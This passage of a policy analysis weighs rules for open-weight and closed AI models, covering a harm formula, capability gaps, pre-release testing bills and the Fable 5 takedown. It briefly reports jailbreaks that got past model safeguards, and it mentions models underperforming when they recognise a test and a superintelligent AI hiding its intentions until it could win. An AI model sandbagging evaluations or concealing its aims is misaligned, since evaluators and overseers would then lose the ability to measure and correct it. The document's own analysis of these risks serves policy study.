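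The baseline should also include closed models, with their safeguards as they work in practice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so independent tests would be useful. But if the result holds, attackers gain much from GLM-5.3 even though closed models of similar ability already exist.

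### A formula for the harm a rule avoids

An analyst can combine the main considerations in one formula:

**Harm avoided = H × c × q × e × (1 − s)**

- **H** is the baseline harm, the harm that the relevant models would cause without the rule.
- **c** is coverage, the share of those models that the rule reaches.
- **q** is compliance, the share of covered developers or models that follow the rule.
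- **e** is effectiveness, the share of the harm that the rule prevents where people obey it.
- **s** is displacement, the part of the prevented harm that returns because people switch to something the rule doesn't reach.

All the factors except H usually lie between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies them, one low value can make an otherwise strong rule ineffective. If each relevant model accounts for an equal share of the harm, a rule that reaches 30% of the models can't prevent more than 30% of the harm. In practice, an analyst should give more weight to the models likely to cause more harm.

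The feasibility tests help set these numbers. If officials have no legal authority over a group of developers, coverage of that group is zero. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not yet open ones. Weak enforcement lowers compliance, and poor technical methods lower effectiveness. These estimates also depend on how a law defines a regulated model, which is often by a threshold such as the amount of computation used in training or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that governments be able to change both the cutoff and what it measures.

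The example below compares a rule on closed developers with a domestic rule on open releases. The numbers are again invented, and H is the same in every row.

| Rule | c | q | e | s | Share of H avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed developers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18.9% |
| Domestic open releases | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.5% |
| Domestic open releases, if domestic firms made most leading open models | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 19.4% |

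The rule on closed developers reaches nearly all the relevant companies, but some evade it and attackers get past half of the protection. The rule on open developers works better where it applies, because officials can easily see whether a company has published its weights, and nobody can download weights it hasn't published. But foreign developers make most of the leading open models in this example, and the rule doesn't reach them. Many users of the blocked models switch to the foreign ones.

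In the last row, only coverage changes, and the open rule does slightly better. Where developers are located can therefore matter more than how well legislators draft the rule. The last row may understate the difference, because users would have fewer foreign open models to switch to if domestic firms made most of the leading ones. If displacement fell from 0.7 to 0.4 as a result, the rule would avoid 38.9% of the harm.

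The assumption of equal H is convenient but probably false. If open models would cause about three times as much harm as closed ones, the open rule in the second row would prevent as much harm as the closed rule, despite its low coverage.

Displacement can also exceed 1. If a strict rule drives customers from a closed service to downloaded models, and they cause more harm there than the rule prevented on the service, the rule increases total harm.

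An analyst also has to avoid counting substitutes twice. If H is the total harm people would cause with the covered models, displacement accounts for the alternatives they could use. But if H is marginal risk, it already excludes the harm that existing alternatives make possible, so s should include only alternatives that appear later.

### Costs and uncertainty

The next step is to subtract the rule's downsides. These include government spending, extra work for developers, and what users lose when a model arrives late or not at all. Harm to competition and to people defending computer systems also counts. For example, The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

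If H is 100 units, the closed rule in the example avoids 18.9 units of harm and the domestic open rule avoids 6.5. Suppose the closed rule also causes losses equivalent to 6 units and the open rule 8. The closed rule then has a net benefit of 12.9 units and the open rule −1.5, so the open rule does more harm than good. Displacement reduces a rule's benefit without necessarily reducing the losses it causes. When users switch to a foreign model, much of the harm returns, but the domestic developer has still lost those users.

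Precise results like these can mislead because nobody knows the inputs so precisely, so it is better to use ranges. For the closed rule, if coverage is between 0.8 and 0.95, compliance between 0.5 and 0.85, effectiveness between 0.3 and 0.7, and displacement between 0.2 and 0.6, the rule could prevent about 5% to 45% of the harm. For the open rule, if coverage is between 0.2 and 0.5, compliance between 0.8 and 0.95, effectiveness between 0.6 and 0.9, and displacement between 0.5 and 0.9, it could prevent about 1% to 21%. The closed rule might be better, but the ranges overlap, so these estimates don't prove it.

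The extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to be at its best or worst at once. But the inputs aren't independent. If the government makes the closed rule stricter, effectiveness might rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but frustrated users might also push displacement up from 0.4 to 0.6. The stricter rule would then avoid 17.6% of the harm, less than the 18.9% under the original rule. An analyst who changed only effectiveness would have predicted an increase to 26.5%.

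It often helps to ask what changes in the inputs would change the answer. With the table's other inputs held fixed, the domestic open rule would match the closed rule if coverage rose from 0.3 to about 0.88, or if displacement fell from 0.7 to about 0.13. People can then look for evidence on whether either change is plausible. Bommasani and colleagues argue that such evidence needn't be limited to harms that have already occurred. Historical cases, simulations and adversarial testing can all help.

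### How far open models trail closed ones

Some of the best evidence on displacement comes from measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. If a government restricts a closed model but an open one can do the same things four months later, the restriction will not limit access to those capabilities for long.

Researchers usually measure this gap by giving models the same tests and finding the date on which a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, it repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. By this measure, open models were four months behind on average.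 When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general measurement. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so measuring it on release day understates the average gap.

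Several groups have measured the gap in cyber ability, which matters more for many of the proposed rules. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test. Researchers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, and had models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the simulated networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

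CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber, but about six months behind overall. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, but cautioned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November.

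| Measurement | Ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | About 5 months |

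These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers used different tests and different definitions of catching up. Most fall between three and seven months, a reasonable range for an estimate.

The true gap could be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found them eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models. But AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

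A single figure can also hide differences between closely related skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on a test of building attacks that exploit them. A regulator worried about working attacks would therefore see a larger gap between the models than one worried about finding vulnerabilities.

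The length of the gap also doesn't show how dangerous the open models are. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind the frontier when it came out and Kimi K3 at 95, a seemingly modest change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for. A four-month lag may therefore be harmless when the frontier is weak but not when it is strong.

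Price affects the harm too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

### What a delay is worth

A rule that only postpones a harm can be worthwhile if people use the time. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In the clearest example, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, GLM-5.3 gave the public similar abilities.

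After finding a vulnerability, developers still have to fix it, and the fix does little until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. So the value of five months depends partly on how quickly software companies distribute their fixes.

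Delaying a release can prevent harm during the delay and give defenders time to reduce later harm. As an invented example, suppose that a new ability would cause 10 units of harm a month once it was public, or 240 over two years. A five-month delay prevents 50 of those units. If defenders use the five months to reduce later harm by 20%, it falls from 190 units to 152, and the total benefit is 88. If they do nothing, the benefit stays at 50, and some of that harm may only be postponed until after the two years. A delay is therefore worth more when someone has a plan for using it.

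The delay a rule causes may also be much shorter than the gap between open and closed models. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind. Amazon published its weights on 1 December, nearly four weeks after Moonshot published those of the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had blocked Ergo, people could still have downloaded the better Chinese model, so by this measure the rule would have caused no delay. If Chinese developers had held back their models instead, the open frontier would have been about three months further behind.

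Open developers can delay releases themselves. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations and strengthened the model's security. Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards easily, which suggests that the delay did little to prevent misuse. The delay could have given defenders some warning, but two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software.

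### Waiting for a small disaster

Governments could also prepare little and act after something goes wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than spend effort and political capital on a ban now.

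His argument rests on the view that people dislike paying to prepare for a disaster but readily accept strong measures after a small one, which he calls the "first foreshock". He therefore thinks advocates of AI safety should press for early action only where waiting for the foreshock would be too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI would be such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't put criminal hacking in this category because, although it might cause billions of dollars in damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

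Bioterrorism is a harder case for Alexander's argument. He notes that most bioterrorists have been bad at it, and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that might have killed one person would then kill two, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything.

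The strongest counterargument, in his view, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold increase. The first attack would then be a catastrophe. He accepts the risk but thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. Even if it didn't, he expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

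The strength of this objection depends on how long the interval lasts and how often people attempt attacks. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings. Suppose each doubling takes two months, so the interval lasts 18 months, and attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. The chance of no attempt during the interval is then about 47%. If AI raised the rate to three attempts a year, the chance would fall to about 1%. Alexander's reply works if AI makes attempts much more common, but he offers no evidence that it would. A wave of hacking might alarm governments enough to act anyway, but their rules could leave biology unaddressed.

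A larger gap in his argument is the assumption that a panicked government can still solve the problem. A ban would stop later domestic releases, but people would keep the weights they had already downloaded, and foreign developers could keep publishing. Public fear might improve compliance, and other governments might join in and raise coverage. But an emergency rule faces the same displacement as any other, and officials would have to write it in a hurry.

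Still, governments have good reasons not to act on every alarm. Guha and colleagues recall the fear in 2010 that synthetic biology would let amateurs build dangerous organisms at home. The predicted disasters didn't happen, and one study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

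Alexander is mainly advising campaigners on how to use their limited goodwill, and officials can prepare now even if they delay a ban on open weights. They can decide what kind of incident would justify a restriction, draft the restriction, and set up the reporting system that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Reporting matters especially for open-weight models because when an attacker runs one on a private computer, investigators may never learn that a model was involved. The public might then treat an early, smaller attack as an ordinary crime, and nobody would demand the response that Alexander is counting on.

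## Testing and approval before release

Testing before release gives officials or independent experts a chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer still controls every copy of the model. A government can require a test but let the developer decide whether to release the model, or it can let officials block a release they consider dangerous. Under a licensing system, the developer has to wait until officials approve, so the model stays unreleased if they do nothing. The effect of official inaction matters much more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

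### Testing a closed model

A testing law needs a threshold that determines which models it covers. Several US proposals set it at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) of training computation. A developer knows how much computation it used before anyone tests the model, but that amount is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold, a measured level of ability above which a rule applies, is a better guide, but someone has to run at least a short test to find out whether a model has crossed it. A law can therefore use computation to decide which models to test and capability to decide what happens next.

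The testers might be the company's own staff, a private firm or government evaluators. The staff know the model best, but their employer wants to release it. Outside testers are more independent but need the company to give them access. If they can test only the finished service, they can't tell whether the model is unable to answer a dangerous question or merely refuses to, so they also need a version that doesn't refuse.

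Testers who have access to a model both with and without its safeguards can measure what it can do and how well the safeguards hold up. They might check how much the version without safeguards would help a novice with a biological weapon, or how far it gets in attacking a simulated company network. Then they try to get the same help from the finished service. A very capable closed model can pass if they rarely succeed.

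Someone also has to decide what test results are acceptable, which a score alone can't settle. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, bases its standard for companies' precautions on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about that.

If the model fails, the company can strengthen its filters, retrain the model or sell it only to customers it has checked, and then ask for another test. It can also release the model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. If the testers wrongly pass the model, the company can still correct the mistake once somebody notices it.

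### Testing an open-weight model

A regulator can use the same threshold and testers for open-weight and closed models, but the tests have to differ. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and alter the model, so testers have to estimate what a capable group could turn the weights into. That estimate has to account for people getting better at altering models in the years after release.

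Testers can't try everything, so they have to assume an attacker with a certain level of skill and money. If they assume too weak an attacker, they will miss dangers, but if they assume too strong an attacker, almost any model will fail, including models that add little risk because an attacker with those resources could train its own.

The developer also has fewer remedies, because better filters won't help. It can retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge, publish a weaker one, offer the model only as a closed service, or withhold the weights until defenders are ready.

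Wrongly approving an open model does more damage than wrongly approving a closed one, because nobody can reverse the release. Suppose, for illustration, that a test misses one dangerous model in ten, and each missed model causes 10 units of harm a month. If a closed developer fixes the fault after a month, the expected harm is 1 unit for each dangerous model tested. If people misuse an open model for 18 months, the expected harm is 18 units. To be equally safe, the test for open models could miss only one dangerous model in 180. The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, because other open models will probably offer the same abilities within months, and a closed developer may take much longer than a month to notice the fault. But regulators still have good reason to require a wider margin of safety for open models.

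### Studies of open-model safeguards

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. To make the model as capable as possible in two areas, they trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They then compared the results with other open and closed models.

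Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI relied partly on these results when it decided to publish the weights.

This was a serious attempt to measure the right thing, and it used an explicit baseline. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the test and made the decision about its own product. The result also depended on how well its engineers trained the dangerous versions, so a less skilled tester could have wrongly reported a low risk. Government evaluators would need similar skills and a lot of computing power to check the result.

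A developer can also try to train a model that would pass the tests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, far more than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

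The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights, and filtering didn't help in the gpt-oss experiment that Casper and colleagues cited. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because a model that writes ordinary software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

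Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic, where he is chief executive, mentions another possible safeguard but gives no results for it: "modular training strategies", which Anthropic studied with AE Studio, a software and research company. An earlier paper with Anthropic researchers, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), shows how this kind of training can work. The researchers trained a small model, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and steered its knowledge of biology into a separate group of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method was used to remove it after training.

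If this worked on large models, a developer could train once, sell the complete model to vetted customers, and publish a version with the dangerous part removed. But an experiment on a model hundreds of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b can't show that the method would work at that scale.

### The voluntary US programme

Under the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, developers can share models with officials, who assess them for national security and cybersecurity risks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Since the order doesn't authorise licensing, a company that receives a worrying result can in principle release the model anyway, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. In the same month, for example, it demanded an export licence for Claude Fable 5.

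In August the White House met technology companies to go over the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the review wouldn't apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies, and added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The difference in scope probably has little practical effect, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an American security review.

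There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. American open models have been less capable than the best closed models. They have also trailed Chinese open models, so delaying an American release might prevent little harm. The government has few qualified testers, and they can learn more from testing the most advanced models. Some open developers are small companies or universities that would struggle with even a voluntary review.

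But most of these are reasons to exempt weak models, and a capability threshold would do that for open and closed models alike. If no American open model is capable enough to need a test, the exemption saves the testers almost no work. If one is, officials may not examine it under the exemption until after the public has downloaded it. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, an American company could plausibly publish an equally capable open model.

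The argument about Chinese models is stronger, but testing can be useful even when it doesn't block a release. Defenders could learn from the results what people will soon be able to do, and testers would gain practice before an American open model takes the lead. A voluntary programme could provide both benefits without the government stopping anyone from publishing.

### One test for every capable model

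In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei proposed requiring tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, and exempting less capable models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. He thinks open models may be riskier, but wants testing to determine whether they are. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category.

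He also disputes the claim in the industry letter on open weights that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Whether access favours attackers or defenders depends largely on the type of threat, which is a reason to test for each one separately.

A single rule would affect open and closed developers differently. Two models with the same abilities could get different results, because only the closed one can rely on its safeguards to pass. This difference may be fair, since the test is meant to estimate what people could do with each model after release. Still, open developers would have to hold back or change models more often, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, might benefit.

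David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, opposes requiring approval before release. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared an agency that approves models to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American office that licenses drivers and is notorious for long waits. Sacks predicted "long queues" of models awaiting approval and said they would handicap the United States, because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints.

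The wait for testing would depend on how many models the rule covers. Suppose two teams each need four weeks to test a model, so together they can test 26 a year. If developers submit 20, the waits will usually be short. If they submit 40, 14 models will be waiting after a year, and the next one submitted will wait about 28 weeks for its test to begin. A rule covering only the handful of leading developers could avoid these delays, but one that also covered every modified version of an open model couldn't, because there are thousands.

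The risk of American companies losing their lead to China also depends on the length of the wait. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A four-week test would have shortened that lead to 36 days. If Claude had waited 28 weeks before the test began, it would have come out 160 days after Kimi. (This assumes that the delay wouldn't have slowed Moonshot too, as it might have if Moonshot had been learning from Claude's answers.) Sacks is right that a slow agency could erase American companies' lead. But a four-week test wouldn't have done so here, and the delay would be even shorter if officials tested the model while the company finished its own checks.

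Kahn replies that plenty of regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco, for example, has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example is a fair reply to the claim that regulation inevitably destroys competition, but not to the claim about China, because AI users can switch to an unregulated foreign model in a few minutes and diners have no similar option. China's labelling rules also don't show that it tests models for dangerous abilities.

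Amodei partly concedes the point about China, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective. He hopes that China would cooperate at least against biological weapons, since it also has an interest in preventing them. His proposal is therefore much easier to apply to American models than to the leading open models, which are now Chinese. Testing only American closed models could still be worthwhile, because for some months after its release a leading closed model may have abilities that no open model has.

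### Who could block a release

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward several ways to make testing compulsory. None had become law.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, relies on private testers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" within a year of the law's passage and again every six months. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that supports the draft, says a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

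Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a verifier for this purpose. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

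Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her new version with two bills from early December and calls it the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which private verifiers test a model and the developer needs approval to release it. Hashim and colleagues write that the Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already treat the voluntary review as something they have to pass.

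The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

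Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is weaker than Amodei's July statement suggests. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a system in which outside evaluators would assess models but could certify themselves. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but a critic quoted by Hashim points out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

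| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Licensed private verifiers | An attorney general asks a court | The release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Private evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department asks a court | The release goes ahead |
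| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary blocks the model | The model still has to meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Private verifiers | Officials withhold approval | The developer has to wait |

The last column matters most for open weights, because nobody can undo a release that goes ahead by default. The MONITOR Act's licence would avoid this problem if its definition of release includes uploading weights. But the licence would also make open developers wait through every delay at the agency, including delays unrelated to their models.

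The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. The text also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" where the change calls for a new risk assessment. A company that had sold access to a model and then published it would therefore have to report on its risks again. That is sensible, because the company could no longer rely on the safeguards that worked on the closed service.

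But the developer could publish the report at the same time as the weights. If the company was too small to need a verifier, officials might learn about the release only after the files were online. Open developers are more likely to be exempt, because a company that gives its models away may earn far less than one that sells access to equally capable models. Large companies such as Amazon would still need a verifier, because the revenue test counts all their businesses.

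The Secretary's emergency orders would extend to altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them, but not someone who had downloaded the weights and was working alone. For an open model, the power would therefore be useful mainly before the weights are published.

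The July text is also stricter about baselines than a marginal-risk test would be. Officials judging whether a model adds to catastrophic risk must ignore information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. An open developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by pointing out that an existing open model gives the same answers. This prevents officials from approving a series of models because each adds only a little risk, but it could also block a release that would have made almost no difference.

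### Who is able to do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed testing framework, warns that a requirement to test before release will be weak unless CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The framework assumes that a new industry of private assessors would do much of the testing. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

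A single agency seems right for testing the largest closed developers, since it can learn how five companies work. Open models are harder to cover because each test takes more work and the developers are more varied. The agency could borrow computing power and specialists for the occasional worst-case test, but it would have to arrange them in advance.

The Washington Examiner opinion article argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet. This is a real problem, but private firms face it too. Competition might lead them to invent better tests or to offer easy ones. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that self-certified auditors would compete to provide the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

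Licensing the verifiers would reduce this danger. Under the July FRONTIER text, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would check that verifiers were independent of the industry and revoke the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But even with private testers, the government would still need its own experts to judge the verifiers' methods.

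Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a federal power to block model releases but disagreed about who should run the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations and for standards set by the government instead of the companies.

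Time is short, whoever does the testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones at least 11 months before the regular tests begin. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft would establish CAISI in law, with a director to oversee evaluations. Congress could pass that part alone and pay for more testers while it debated who should have the power to block a release.

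### Staying under the threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a law requires testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the testing takes two months and costs several million dollars. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could avoid testing by stopping at 0.99 × 10²⁶. It would use about 6% less computation, and the model would probably be only slightly less capable. Companies can also use better data or more efficient methods to get a stronger model from the same computation.

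Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in efficiency when setting the threshold but could only raise it, even though such improvements are a reason to lower it. If efficiency doubled every year, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only a quarter as many. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that ability, but lowering it would require a new act of Congress.

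Open weights create another gap, because one developer can stop training a model just below the threshold and another can continue. The July text counts the original training together with later modifications, so a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would cross the threshold after another 0.2 × 10²⁶. But it is less clear whether a small company that did only the final part would count as the developer of a frontier model. If it did, it could have to file federal reports for adapting someone else's model, but excluding it could let two developers avoid the rule by dividing the work.

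A capability threshold is harder to evade by changing the training plan, but a developer can still try to make the model do badly on the test. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test. Further training can sometimes bring out abilities that a model hasn't shown, so the worst-case method is also useful for checking suspicious results from closed models.

A regulator could combine the two kinds of threshold. Developers would notify it of any training run above a fairly low level of computation, a short test would identify the capable models, and only those would need the full examination. The regulator could also test a random sample of models just below the line. Open models would have to take the short test before upload, and the test would have to include some further training, so even this lighter system would need testers available at short notice.

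## Enforcing rules on a closed developer

A regulator can still give orders to a closed developer after it releases a model, because the developer and its hosts run every copy. The regulator can tell the developer to withdraw the model, limit who may use it, strengthen its safeguards, keep records or check customers' identities. The best evidence of how this works is the US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

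### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable, and officials hadn't objected.

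Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials.

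According to the Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. But officials described export controls as a "last resort" after hours of pleading, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

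The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that he gave no details of the danger. The company cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

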